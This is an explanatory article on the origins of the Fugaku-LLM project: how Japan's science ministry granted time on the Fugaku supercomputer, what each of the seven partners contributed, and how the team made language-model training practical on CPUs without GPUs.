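# The origins of the Fugaku-LLM project and its research consortium

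## How a language-model project got time on Fugaku in 2023

Fugaku-LLM is a large language model for Japanese and English with 13 billion parameters. Three Japanese universities, the state research institute RIKEN and the companies Fujitsu, CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies trained it on RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku and made it public on 10 May 2024. Rio Yokota, a professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech), led the team, according to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024). The work had begun a year earlier, when Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) let four organisations use Fugaku through a channel it had created for important or urgent government business. Almost everything on record about how the project began comes from the ministry and the partners.

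### Language models and the machine

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. During training, the network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²¹ operations for every 100 billion tokens.

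The best-known models of 2023 needed far more computation. In October of that year, the project's members told MEXT in Tokyo Tech's slides, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について*, that GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10²³ operations to train. They put GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, at ten times the GPT-3 figure and estimated GPT-4 at a hundred times. They also calculated that one successful training run on Fugaku, using every processor at a quarter of its theoretical speed, would take about 13 days for GPT-3, about four months for GPT-3.5 and about three and a half years for GPT-4, not counting the trial runs beforehand.

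RIKEN's Center for Computational Science in Kobe runs Fugaku and developed it together with Fujitsu. The machine has 158,976 nodes, each with a single A64FX, a general-purpose processor (CPU) designed by Fujitsu. It has no GPUs, which perform many calculations at once and are the usual processors for training language models. Fugaku led the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by numerical speed, from June 2020 until the American machine Frontier overtook it in 2022. MEXT's *「富岳」、HPCI関連の最近の取組状況について* (2023), a progress paper dated 31 May 2023, lists Fugaku's positions in the rankings released on 22 May. It was second in the TOP500, third in a ranking for AI-type calculation, and still first in two others, for realistic applications and for big data. The partners announced the language-model project on the same day as those rankings, and Fujitsu's English version of the announcement (2023) still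 described Fugaku as "the most powerful supercomputer in the world".

Time on Fugaku was scarce. MEXT budgeted about 15.2 billion yen for running it in fiscal 2023 (April 2023 to March 2024). Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN centre, told a Ministry of Finance study group in *富岳の挑戦* (2023) that energy prices had forced RIKEN to switch off about a third of the nodes from late July to early November 2022.

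### The spring of 2023

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. On 3 February 2023 Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) set up a project team on AI under the member of parliament Masaaki Taira, and by late March the team had held seven hearings with researchers, companies and officials. Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, told the team that a change on the scale of the combustion engine, the semiconductor or the internet was under way. The hearings led to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), or AI White Paper. The draft of 30 March contains the full argument, and the final summary of 13 April, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), keeps the same main headings.

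The draft is rather cautious about building foundation models in Japan. These are large general models, such as LLMs, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Many of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive one in the short term with domestic resources alone. The party therefore recommended that Japanese companies and researchers use foreign platforms to gain experience, and that the state meanwhile keep funding the basic ability to build such models at home, partly to train young researchers. It also wanted more Japanese text in the training data of both foreign and domestic models, warning that the country's competitiveness would suffer directly if AI handled Japanese matters worse than others.

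The draft's passage on computing comes closest to the Fugaku project. According to the draft, recent research had shown that the performance of foundation models rose dramatically once training reached 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, which very few organizations in the world could supply. A single run might take months, a good model took repeated attempts, and a Japanese company or institute would struggle to secure the machines alone. The LDP team noted that foreign governments were already spending on computing, including $2.6 billion by the United States for an AI computing and data platform and £900 million by Britain for supercomputers. It asked the Japanese government to expand domestic computing resources and let public and private organizations share them.

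The draft's example, though, was ABCI, the GPU-equipped AI cloud of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and it never mentions Fugaku. MEXT's stated reasons for the Fugaku project, given less than two months later, resemble the party's argument about computing. Neither text establishes a link, though the one may have encouraged the other. According to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*, ABCI ran its own programme for such work, called "Large Language Model Building Support", in fiscal 2023. The Fugaku project got computing time through an older route, which MEXT had designed with epidemics and typhoons in mind.

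### The policy-response quota

That route was the policy-response quota (政策対応枠), Fugaku time for tasks that the government considers important or urgent. MEXT set out the procedure in a short notice on 26 January 2021, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」の政策対応枠の運用について*. The ministry's basic policy of July 2020 had given examples of eligible tasks, which did not include language models: infection control, weather and disaster prevention, other state research projects, and international cooperation in computing.

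A public body proposes a task directly to MEXT, without an open call, and the head of the ministry's Research Promotion Bureau submits the proposal to the High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI) planning committee. HPCI is the network that links Fugaku to Japan's other research supercomputers. In 2023 the committee had thirteen members from universities, research institutes and companies, including a deputy director at another RIKEN centre. It considers the policy background, the content of the task, its users and the amount of computing. If it approves, the bureau head notifies the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology (RIST), the "registered institution" that is legally responsible for selecting Fugaku's users. RIST immediately convenes its own selection committee, chooses the users in light of the first review, adjusts the computing allocation where necessary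 and informs RIKEN, which must let the users start without delay.

To save time in a real emergency, both committees can decide in writing without meeting, or the bureau head can decide alone, notify RIST, and report to the planning committee afterwards.

MEXT's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利活用促進の基本方針*, a set of slides from mid-2021, lists what the planning committee should look for in a task. The task must be important or urgent as policy, for instance because it is part of a government research plan or meets a concrete administrative need. It must involve a calculation that only Fugaku makes possible, with a sound estimate of the computing required. The team must have the right skills and be prepared for large-scale work. A task may run for several years, but the committee reviews it afresh each year.

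MEXT also counts the quota for policy tasks separately from Fugaku's regular time. It divides the regular time among general users (about 40%), industry (about 15%), a programme for early results (about 40%) and RIKEN's own tuning and support work (about 10%), rounded shares that add up to slightly more than 100%. Policy tasks get time on top of this, so a ministry with an urgent problem does not have to compete with physicists and engineers in the ordinary calls for proposals. In its notice, MEXT set no upper limit on the quota.

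In return for machine time, users accept that their results are public by default, and only the planning committee can grant an exception. Every user must also file a report, which RIST publishes, and tell MEXT about progress when the ministry asks. The rules do not require a peer-reviewed paper or a patent. For a language-model project, openness was therefore a condition of the machine time from the start, regardless of the partners' wishes.

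The first tasks included simulations of how droplets spread the coronavirus, which the Cabinet Secretariat requested in 2021. MEXT credits this work with helping to bring full audiences back to concert halls and cinemas. The Environment Ministry wanted to assess short-lived pollutants that affect the climate, and the Japan Meteorological Agency wanted to improve its forecasts of typhoons and of the stationary rain bands that cause floods. The Cabinet Office asked for a study of how a great earthquake south of Tokyo would shake tall buildings, estimated to need 5 million node-hours (a node-hour is one node working for one hour). The fiscal-2022 edition of MEXT's slides, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利活用促進の基本方針*, gives a figure of 2.5 million for the earthquake study and lists the droplet and weather work as continuing.

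### Who proposed the project, and how much time it received

MEXT's paper of 31 May 2023 lists four quota tasks for the new fiscal year. Three concern rain, earthquakes and droplets. The fourth is to develop a method for the distributed parallel training of LLMs on Fugaku, which splits the training of one model across many processors that work at the same time and exchange results. Use of the machine was to begin in late May.

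The information section of MEXT's Research Promotion Bureau proposed the project. The bureau's head takes proposals to the planning committee, and the same section prepared the paper, so the ministry was in effect both applicant and gatekeeper. The two committees were the only outside check. The project also had a different kind of purpose from the others on the list. The Meteorological Agency wanted better forecasts, and the Cabinet Office wanted to know which buildings were at risk. MEXT argued that computing power largely determines how good an AI model is, that Japan urgently needed a computing environment for research on foundation models, and that the project would train an LLM to test whether massively parallel training on Fugaku was useful. A study of how to train on Fugaku needs Fugaku almost by definition, so the project easily meets the second of the 2021 criteria. The criteria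 did not really cover the harder question of whether Fugaku was the right machine in Japan for building a language model.

It is less clear how the project was approved. The paper for the committee's 31 May meeting, a week after the official start, already lists the project as adopted but gives no approval date. The committee may have agreed earlier by e-mail, which the paper mentions as one way to handle new quota tasks, or the bureau head may have used the emergency route.

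A search found no figure for the language-model project's time on Fugaku. MEXT's list does not include node-hours, but RIKEN publishes them for each project, at least for fiscal 2022. Its *利用研究課題一覧（2022年度実施課題）* shows that one particle-physics project was granted 19.1 million node-hours and used 14 million. RIKEN's list for fiscal 2023 may well include the language-model project.

The closest available figure for the computing time granted is an estimate of the time needed. Matsuoka told the Finance Ministry's study group in July 2023 that about 10 million node-hours would be enough to train a model equivalent to GPT-3.5, and that MEXT had responded through the policy-response quota. The estimate looks low. Ten million node-hours is less than three days on the whole machine, but the project's October slides give 32 days for GPT-3.5, even with every processor running at its theoretical peak.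 Three days at that peak would be roughly enough for GPT-3. Perhaps "equivalent" meant a smaller model of similar quality, but the July slide includes no explanation.

Matsuoka also gave the ministry a strategic reason that the partners' announcement had left out. He argued that Japan had fallen behind in building foundation models, and that a country without the technology might one day find its access to other people's AI restricted. Japan was still among the leaders in supercomputing, and he said it should use that lead to catch up in AI while it lasted.

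### The announcement of 22 May 2023

Tokyo Tech, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN announced the project on 22 May 2023. Tokyo Tech's Japanese press release, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), which has the same title as the October slides, describes the project as the development of a distributed parallel training method for LLMs in Fugaku's policy-response quota. The project, numbered hp230254, could use the quota from 24 May 2023 to 31 March 2024. Tokyo Tech led the project, and the other three shared the work on data, speed and communication between nodes.

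The project's official goal was to develop a way of training LLMs. The four organisations wanted to give universities and companies in Japan an environment for building these models, to strengthen the country's AI research and to make Fugaku more valuable to science and industry. They planned to publish their results in fiscal 2024 on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and AI models. In October, the project's slides for MEXT listed the expected outputs in more detail, starting with the environment and the know-how, followed by the language models that the team would build during its test runs.

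In the same press release, Kentaro Inui, a professor at Tohoku University, one of the partners, said they would build an open-source LLM centred on Japanese data and open to commercial use. Its training data would be traceable so that researchers could study bias and false statements properly. The announcement therefore had two aims, a method in its title and a Japanese model in Inui's comment, and achieving one would not guarantee the other.

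The names of both the quota and the model vary between sources. In official English texts, Fujitsu described the quota as "initiatives for use of Fugaku defined by Japanese policy", while the release of May 2024, which AIwire (2024) reprinted, has "Fugaku policy-supporting proposal". Both texts give the same project number. In his slides, Matsuoka called the model "GPT Fugaku" in July 2023 and "GPT-Fugaku" in October, after OpenAI's GPT series. By 9 February 2024, Fujitsu was using 富岳LLM, or Fugaku LLM, in *富士通の生成AI技術*, a talk by Kenichi Kobayashi (2024), one of its research directors.

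The project's period in the quota ended on 31 March 2024, and MEXT's next list, *「富岳」政策対応枠の利用課題（令和6年度）* (2024), again includes only projects on infection, weather and earthquakes. The partners released the model under its final name about six weeks after the period ended.

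## The seven partners and what each contributed

Four organisations started the project in May 2023, and three more joined on 15 August. The partners described the division of work as follows.

| Partner | Joined | Lead at release | Role announced in May 2023 | Role reported in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) | May 2023 | Rio Yokota | Overall charge; parallelising and speeding up LLMs | Overall charge; parallelisation and faster communication |
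| Tohoku University | May 2023 | Keisuke Sakaguchi | Collecting training data; choosing models | Collecting training data; choosing the model |
| Fujitsu | May 2023 | Koichi Shirahata | Speeding up LLMs | Faster calculation and communication; pre-training and fine-tuning |
| RIKEN | May 2023 | Mohamed Wahib | Distributed parallelisation and faster communication; speeding up LLMs | Distributed parallelisation and faster communication |
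| Nagoya University | 15 August 2023 | Koji Nishiguchi | Possible partner: multimodal data and training methods for manufacturing | Study of how to apply Fugaku-LLM to 3D shape generation |
| CyberAgent | 15 August 2023 | Shota Sasaki | Possible partner: data and technology for building LLMs | Providing training data |
| Kotoba Technologies | 15 August 2023 | Noriyuki Kojima | Not mentioned | Porting the deep-learning framework to Fugaku |

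The leads and final roles come from Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), the Japanese press release that accompanied the model. The exact August date comes from the partners' October 2023 slides for MEXT. Tokyo Tech's English release gives the impression that all seven started together. These documents describe the kind of work each partner did but not how much, since none gives staff numbers or budgets for individual partners.

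### Tokyo Tech and RIKEN

Tokyo Tech was in overall charge of the project and had experience running deep learning and scientific simulations on GPUs. For Fugaku, it worked on combining three ways of splitting a model across nodes and on speeding up the exchange of results between them. Yokota worked at the university's Global Scientific Information and Computing Center. The October slides also list Yokota as one of two people responsible for inference and performance in Aurora GenAI, a project to build scientific AI models around the American supercomputer Aurora. Toshio Endo, a professor at the same centre, said in Fujitsu's English version of the May 2023 announcement that the university wanted to use Fugaku's capacity for large-scale deep learning to strengthen AI research in Japan.

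RIKEN supplied Fugaku and worked on the same two problems as Tokyo Tech, parallelisation and communication. Matsuoka explained in the announcement that RIKEN needed the project because the SVE feature of Fugaku's A64FX processor can accelerate AI applications only if someone writes and tunes the software for it. A working set of tools for LLMs would therefore make Fugaku more useful to AI researchers.

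RIKEN provided the hardware and part of the engineering for Fugaku-LLM, while Tokyo Tech managed the project, CyberAgent supplied training data and Fujitsu carried out the training. People might still call it RIKEN's model, since even the partners' October slides list it among Japanese LLM projects as "理研(GPT-Fugaku)", or "RIKEN (GPT-Fugaku)". The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* credits two partners in its headline but covers the tasks of all seven. RIKEN's own notice of the release describes a team with seven leaders, including Wahib.

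Sources also disagree slightly about who represented RIKEN. In *構造設計のための3D生成AI*, a talk given two months after the release, Nishiguchi (2024) named Kento Sato instead of Wahib. Both may well have worked on the project.

### Fujitsu

Fujitsu designed Fugaku's processor and had worked on language models before ChatGPT appeared. In his February 2024 talk, Kobayashi mentioned a Japanese model with 3.9 billion parameters that the company had built using ABCI.

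The company's listed role changed more than any other founder's. In May 2023 its only task was the "acceleration of LLMs". A year later it had worked on calculation, communication and pipeline parallelism, in which different groups of nodes hold different layers of the model. It had also carried out the pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text, and the fine-tuning, a shorter run that adapts the model to particular tasks such as answering questions. The partners gave no reason for the change, but the May 2023 list had not assigned anyone to train a model. The official goal was a training method, and somebody had to take on the model itself once the team decided to release one.

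According to Kobayashi, the model also used Fujitsu's technology for its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Neither list mentions this contribution. Kobayashi's example was こんにちは世界！ ("Hello, world!"), which has eight characters. ChatGPT's tokenizer cut it into 13 tokens and Fujitsu's into three. With fewer tokens per sentence, a model needs less computation to read or write text and can take in a longer text at once.

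Fujitsu was also the most explicit about what it hoped to gain. Seishi Okamoto, the head of its research arm, said in May 2023 that the company would bring the results into Kozuchi, its platform for offering AI tools to customers. Kobayashi later said that Fujitsu would fine-tune the model for particular kinds of business and for software development, and make lighter versions that used less power. Customers could run such a model on their own premises, which Kobayashi thought would suit organisations with confidential data, such as local governments that keep personal information on machines cut off from the internet. On the day of the release, Fujitsu began offering Fugaku-LLM through its Research Portal, where people can try the company's new technology for free.

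### Tohoku University and CyberAgent

Tohoku University brought expertise in processing Japanese text. In the May 2023 announcement, Inui cited the university's experience in designing language models around the features of Japanese. Tokyo Tech's Japanese version of the announcement listed Sakaguchi and Yokota as contacts for the project. Tohoku was to collect the training data and choose the model's design, which The Next Platform traces to GPT-2, an earlier open model from OpenAI. Inui saw the benefit as scientific because the model's training data would be traceable.

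CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, was already building language models, and the October slides list it among the Japanese companies active in the field. Sasaki was a research scientist at its AI Lab. The company gave the project Japanese text it had collected, so its work overlapped with Tohoku's. According to The Next Platform, CyberAgent curated the dataset and Tohoku helped to collect it. The partners' own list separates their roles less clearly, and Tohoku may have ended up with a smaller share of the data work than it had planned in May.

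CyberAgent's motives are harder to establish than Fujitsu's because neither announcement includes a comment from CyberAgent. The company builds Japanese models, so it could expect to learn from a large training run on unfamiliar hardware. The licence also allows anyone, including CyberAgent, to use the finished model commercially.

### Kotoba Technologies

Kotoba Technologies was not in the May 2023 announcement because it did not yet exist. Kojima, who has a doctorate from Cornell University, and Jungo Kasai, who has one from the University of Washington, founded it in July 2023, according to Kotoba Technologies (2025). The company joined the project about a month later. Its task was to adapt Megatron-DeepSpeed, open-source software for training large models, to run on Fugaku, which the software's developers had not designed it for.

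Kotoba gives Kojima a larger part than the official list does. According to its slides, Kojima started LLM projects on Fugaku and ABCI and led them as a central member, and the company was formed when researchers trained in the United States teamed up with people who were building a Japanese LLM on Fugaku. The partners' announcements put Tokyo Tech in charge from the beginning and mention Kojima only at the release. Both accounts can be true if Kojima worked on the idea personally before founding a company. The October slides give some support to this. They include a May 2023 speed measurement of a language model's basic architecture on Fugaku, so some version of the software was running there before Kotoba existed, though the slides do not identify who prepared it.

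The project gave Kotoba, then a few weeks old, a chance to work on a national supercomputer with much larger organisations. The company still presents Fugaku-LLM as evidence of its experience in large-scale training. *AI Interpreting Startup Kotoba Raises USD 11.8M in Seed Round 2*, from the language-industry news site Slator, also traces the company's origins to the Fugaku project, but dates its founding to late 2023.

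### Nagoya University

Nagoya's contribution changed the most from the original plan. In May 2023 the founders expected the university to develop data and training methods for multimodal models, which handle more than text, for use in manufacturing. By the release, this had become a study of how Fugaku-LLM might be used to generate 3D shapes.

Nishiguchi is a specialist in computational mechanics who worked at RIKEN's computing centre from 2016 to 2020, on projects for Fugaku and its predecessor, the K computer. When Nagoya joined the language-model project, Nishiguchi already had a separate project on Fugaku, begun in October 2022. Its long-term aim was to help design the very large aluminium castings that Tesla and other carmakers use in car bodies. As a test case, the team chose a crash box, a part that absorbs energy in a collision. They generated 10,114 shapes by varying the direction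 of the load, then simulated a crash for each one. Each simulation took two and a half hours on 32 nodes, so the whole set would need about 800,000 node-hours.

The team then trained a neural network on the shapes and the energy each had absorbed. An engineer could give the network a target energy, a load direction, a volume and a height, and it would produce new shapes to match. When the team simulated 340 of these shapes, the energy absorbed matched the target with an average accuracy of 95.7%.

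This network takes numbers as input, so the user has to understand structural mechanics. Nishiguchi wanted designers, marketers and artists to be able to state their requirements in ordinary language and have the results explained to them, and a language model could make this possible. In the July 2024 talk, this was still a plan. Nagoya therefore contributed a possible use for Fugaku-LLM, and the partners did not credit it with any part in building the model.

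Nishiguchi, Toida and colleagues continued this work in *3D Generative AI Based on DeepSDF* (2025), increasing the number of simulated cases to 21,998. By then, Nishiguchi held a second post in RIKEN's division for AI in science. Ito, Nishiguchi and colleagues worked with Toyota Systems on combining language models with 3D shapes in *A fundamental study on the inference capability of LLMs for mechanical performance*.

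### Ties between the partners

Several of the partners had worked together before. RIKEN and Fujitsu had developed Fugaku, and on 20 October 2022 Fujitsu and Tokyo Tech opened a joint laboratory on the university's Suzukakedai campus in Yokohama (Fujitsu and Tokyo Tech, 2022). About 20 researchers from both sides were to find out what slowed down AI and scientific programs on existing processors, and then design better hardware and software. Tokyo Tech was responsible for the basic research and Fujitsu for turning the results into products. Endo was one of the laboratory's deputy heads and Yokota was a member. When the language-model project began seven months later, Endo said the project would use the laboratory.

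The partners were also linked through an LLM study group at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Sadao Kurohashi founded the group, later named LLM-jp, in May 2023, the month the Fugaku project began. It started with about 30 language researchers. The member list in the partners' October slides includes laboratories or centres at Tokyo Tech, Tohoku, Nagoya and RIKEN, as well as CyberAgent and Fujitsu. Kotoba is the only partner not listed. The overlap is limited, though, since Nishiguchi's laboratory is not on the list and RIKEN took part through centres other than the one that runs Fugaku.

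The teams that built the models overlapped closely, though. *LLM-jp* (2024), the group's own paper, credits Sakaguchi with co-leading its work on training text and helping develop its tokenizers. Yokota helped set up the computers, and Sasaki was one of two people who trained the group's first model, which had 13 billion parameters, like Fugaku-LLM. LLM-jp trained it on GPUs and released it on 20 October 2023, more than six months before Fugaku-LLM was released.

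People with experience of training large models were scarce. According to the paper, nobody in LLM-jp's model-building team in May 2023 had solid experience of pre-training a model with more than 10 billion parameters across more than ten computing nodes. LLM-jp and Fugaku-LLM could learn from each other's mistakes, but they also needed time from some of the same researchers.

The tokenizer is the clearest case of one project using the other's work. LLM-jp began with the Fugaku project's version. The Fugaku developers had first split the Japanese training text into words so that the tokenizer could not learn long stock phrases from websites as single tokens. They made separate vocabularies for Japanese and English, merged them and removed the duplicates. Finally, they recalculated each token's probability on unsplit text so that the tokenizer would work on ordinary text. This method let them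 decide how much of the vocabulary to give each language. LLM-jp kept the method, added computer code as a third category and retrained the tokenizer on its own text.

### The partners since the release

On 1 October 2024, Tokyo Tech merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University to form the Institute of Science Tokyo, or Science Tokyo. The joint laboratory with Fujitsu was due to close in March 2026, but Science Tokyo extended it by a year and added research on quantum computers (Science Tokyo, 2026).

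RIKEN is preparing Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT. The machine, planned for 2030, will be the first Japanese flagship supercomputer with GPUs, according to Nagoya University (2026). Sato, whom Nishiguchi had named as RIKEN's representative, leads a RIKEN study of how FugakuNEXT and later flagship machines should work with Japan's other research supercomputers, partly to support AI in science.

LLM-jp has grown to more than 2,600 participants, and its newest models perform as well in Japanese as similar open models from OpenAI and Alibaba, according to NII's own evaluation.

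Kotoba has moved from text models to speech models. The Japanese government's GENIAC programme, which supports generative AI development, selected the company twice, and Kotoba used the programme to train speech models on Nvidia GPUs. It now sells models that recognise, produce and translate speech, mainly in Japanese, Korean and Chinese. GamesBeat's *Kotoba Technologies raises $10M for real-time voice AI platform in East Asia* put its total funding at $23 million and its translation app's users at more than 180,000.

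Yokota leads model training for Swallow, a family of open Japanese models from two Science Tokyo laboratories and the institute that runs ABCI. People had downloaded its models 2.3 million times by February 2026, according to Swallow LLM's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development*. The team built that month's releases on foreign models, whereas Fugaku-LLM's developers had trained theirs from scratch. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that are better at Japanese. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes similar improvements to models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

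## How the partners made training practical without GPUs

Fugaku led the TOP500 for two years, but its processor, the A64FX, is slow at the arithmetic that language models need most. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Neural networks can learn with 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations usually need. GPU makers have added circuits for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, but the A64FX has none.

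In their October 2023 slides for MEXT, the project's members compared the A64FX with the H100, then Nvidia's leading GPU. The A64FX peaks at 6.76 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and 13.5 trillion in 16-bit. For the H100 they listed 67 trillion and 1,979 trillion. The H100 reaches the last figure only with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips two of every four numbers in a matrix. Ordinary training does not use that mode, and without it the H100 peaks at about 990 trillion, which is still about 73 times the A64FX's 16-bit peak. The A64FX figures assume the chip's faster "boost" setting. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku" (2021)* gives 6.14 and 12.3 trillion for the normal setting.

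Fugaku makes up for slow processors by having many of them. Together they can reach 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. At that speed, training would take 3.3 days for GPT-3 and 328 days for GPT-4, but the members expected it to take four times as long in practice. They guessed that OpenAI had 25,000 GPUs running at half their peak speed, which would train GPT-4 in about 90 days. Fugaku would therefore need nearly 15 times as long, even using every node. A factor of two in that gap came from Fugaku running at about a quarter of its peak speed rather than half, which better software could fix.

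In their estimates, the members used 32-bit speeds for Fugaku and 16-bit speeds for OpenAI. The format assumed for OpenAI was bfloat16, which covers the same range of magnitudes as a 32-bit number but with fewer digits. Fugaku's A64FX processor does not support bfloat16, and its own 16-bit format has a much narrower range, so very small corrections to the model can round to zero. The Next Platform presumed that the team moved as much of the training as possible to 16 bits, but the partners did not state the format in their releases. The 32-bit peak is the safer basis for estimates because the project used it in its own.

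When the work began in May 2023, training ran at about 10% of Fugaku's theoretical peak. By September the team had reached 25%, and its target was 50%. Kobayashi explained the target in a July 2023 interview with Fujitsu, saying the project expected to use about 30,000 nodes, a fifth of the machine. A calculation the size of GPT-3's would take about 150 days on those nodes, and the team hoped to cut this to about 30.

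### Porting the software

The team first had to get a standard training program running on Fugaku. It chose Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program for training one model on many processors, with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which saves memory and speeds up training. Both run on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks. Megatron-LM trains Transformers, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all LLMs use. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers representing every token using the other tokens.

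*Megatron-DeepSpeed*, from the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States (ALCF), describes the program as a library for training on "any GPU". Such programs use one set of GPU routines for arithmetic and another for messages between processors. Neither set works on Fugaku's A64FX processor, so a port has to replace both with software for that processor and Fugaku's network. The partners published Kotoba's port on GitHub as DeepSpeedFugaku, the library named on the model card.

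Fujitsu had already adapted oneDNN, a library of basic deep-learning routines, to the A64FX's instruction set. Its engineers wrote a tool that generates machine code while the program runs, to use the processor's wide vector instructions. According to oneAPI's *Developer Story*, this made training 9.2 times faster and running trained models 7.8 times faster. Two Tokyo Tech researchers had also compared the speed of Transformers on GPUs and on the A64FX in *GPUとA64FXにおけるTransformerの性能比較 (2023)*, which appeared two months before the project started. The team therefore understood much of the problem in advance. But they needed more than a working port, because a program can give correct results on a new processor and still leave most of it idle.

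### Faster matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication matters so much in training because it accounts for nearly all of the roughly six operations needed per parameter and token. To predict the next token, the network multiplies its numbers by each parameter and adds up the products, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the layers to learn from the error, which takes about four more. One round of multiplication passes the error to the layer below, and another calculates how to change each parameter.

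According to *CORTEX (2024)*, the A64FX has 48 computing cores, each with two vector units that handle sixteen 32-bit numbers at once. Each unit can multiply and add in the same step, and takes 2.2 billion steps per second in boost mode. Multiplying these figures gives the peak of 6.76 trillion operations per second. But the processor's memory can deliver only about 256 billion 32-bit numbers per second, so the cores have to wait for data unless they use each number about 26 times after loading it.

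A good matrix library avoids waiting for data from memory by cutting matrices into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the cores and reusing each block. This works well for large matrices, but a Transformer also produces many small ones, especially in attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. If a library treats every small product as a separate job, it spends much of its time starting jobs and fetching numbers. Batch multiplication handles many small products together and can spread them over the cores.

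The project's members told MEXT that they needed a dedicated library to get good performance from Transformers. At the release, the partners reported a sixfold gain in computing speed. Tokyo Tech applied this figure to computation in LLM training generally in its Japanese announcement, but only to matrix multiplication in the English version. The English wording is more plausible, because a sixfold speedup of the whole training process would have raised it from 10% to 60% of peak, well beyond the team's own target.

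Speeding up matrix multiplication speeds up training by a smaller factor, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. The partners did not publish a breakdown of training time, but suppose for illustration that matrix multiplication took 72% of it. Making the multiplication six times faster would reduce its share to 12% of the original time. With the other 28% unchanged, training would take 40% of the original time, making it 2.5 times faster. That happens to equal the improvement from 10% to 25% between May and September 2023.

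The Japanese release is also vague about the baseline for the sixfold figure, calling it "existing technology." It cites a presentation, *Implementation of Batch Matrix Multiplication for Large Language Model Training on A64FX CPUs*, given at the chip conference COOL Chips 27 in April 2024. The table of contents of the conference proceedings (IEEE, 2024) does not list it, so it may have been a poster. The baseline was most likely the matrix library already available on Fugaku, but the release does not name a library, a version or the matrix sizes.

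### Splitting the work across nodes

A single node could not train the model, however good its matrix library, because it has only 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A common training method in 32-bit arithmetic needs about 16 bytes per parameter: four for the parameter, four for its latest correction and eight for running averages of earlier corrections. For 13 billion parameters, that is 208 GB, which would fill the memory of at least six nodes and part of a seventh, before counting intermediate results. Kazuki Fujii and Yokota noted in *大規模言語モデルの分散並列学習* that even an H100 GPU with 80 GB could hardly train a model with 7 billion parameters, and that training on a single GPU would take unrealistically long anyway.

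The Fugaku team combined three ways of dividing the work. The simplest is data parallelism, in which many copies of the model process different pieces of text at the same time. After each step the copies average their corrections so that they stay identical, and no copy can finish the step until the averages arrive. Adding copies also increases the amount of text used for each correction. Beyond a certain point the extra text improves each correction very little, so adding copies wastes computing time even on a perfect network.

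Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across a group of nodes. Each node multiplies the same tokens by its own slice, and the group then combines the partial results. Megatron-LM's method requires two such exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The nodes have to wait for one another each time, so tensor parallelism needs a particularly fast connection. Each node of the ABCI machines that Fujii and Yokota used for Swallow has eight GPUs, which can exchange these results within the node. A Fugaku node has only one processor, so processors on Fugaku have to exchange them over the network.

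In pipeline parallelism, each group of nodes passes the results of its layers to the next group. This requires much less communication, but the last group is idle until the first results reach it, and the first group finishes before the last one does. Training programs reduce the waiting by cutting each batch of text into smaller pieces. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, the nodes are idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. Eight groups and 32 pieces, for example, would leave them idle 18% of the time.

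The number of nodes equals the number of copies of the model times the number of tensor slices times the number of pipeline groups. The final training run used 13,824 nodes. For example, if the team had cut each matrix into four slices and the layers into eight groups, each copy would have occupied 32 nodes and the machine would have trained 432 copies at once. The actual division does not appear in the releases. According to the slides for MEXT, the team used tensor and pipeline parallelism to keep the number of copies down, and speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes. The members attributed this scaling to Fugaku's fast network.

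### All-reduce on the Tofu network

Data parallelism and tensor parallelism both depend on an operation called all-reduce. Each node starts with its own list of numbers and must end with the sum of all the lists. A common method arranges the nodes in a ring and cuts each list into as many pieces as there are nodes. Each node adds its own numbers to the piece it receives and passes the result to its neighbour, until every node holds one fully summed piece. A second trip round the ring gives every node all the summed pieces. Each node sends about twice as many numbers as its list contains, however many nodes take part.

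For a model with 13 billion parameters, the corrections in 32-bit form fill 52 GB. A node that held the whole model would send about 104 GB after every step. A single link in Fugaku's network carries 6.8 GB per second, according to *CORTEX*, so this would take at least 15 seconds. If 32 nodes share one copy of the model, each sends only about 3.3 GB, which takes half a second. Sending half the data round the ring in each direction would halve that time. These estimates leave out delays, but they show how splitting the model also reduces the time data parallelism spends on communication.

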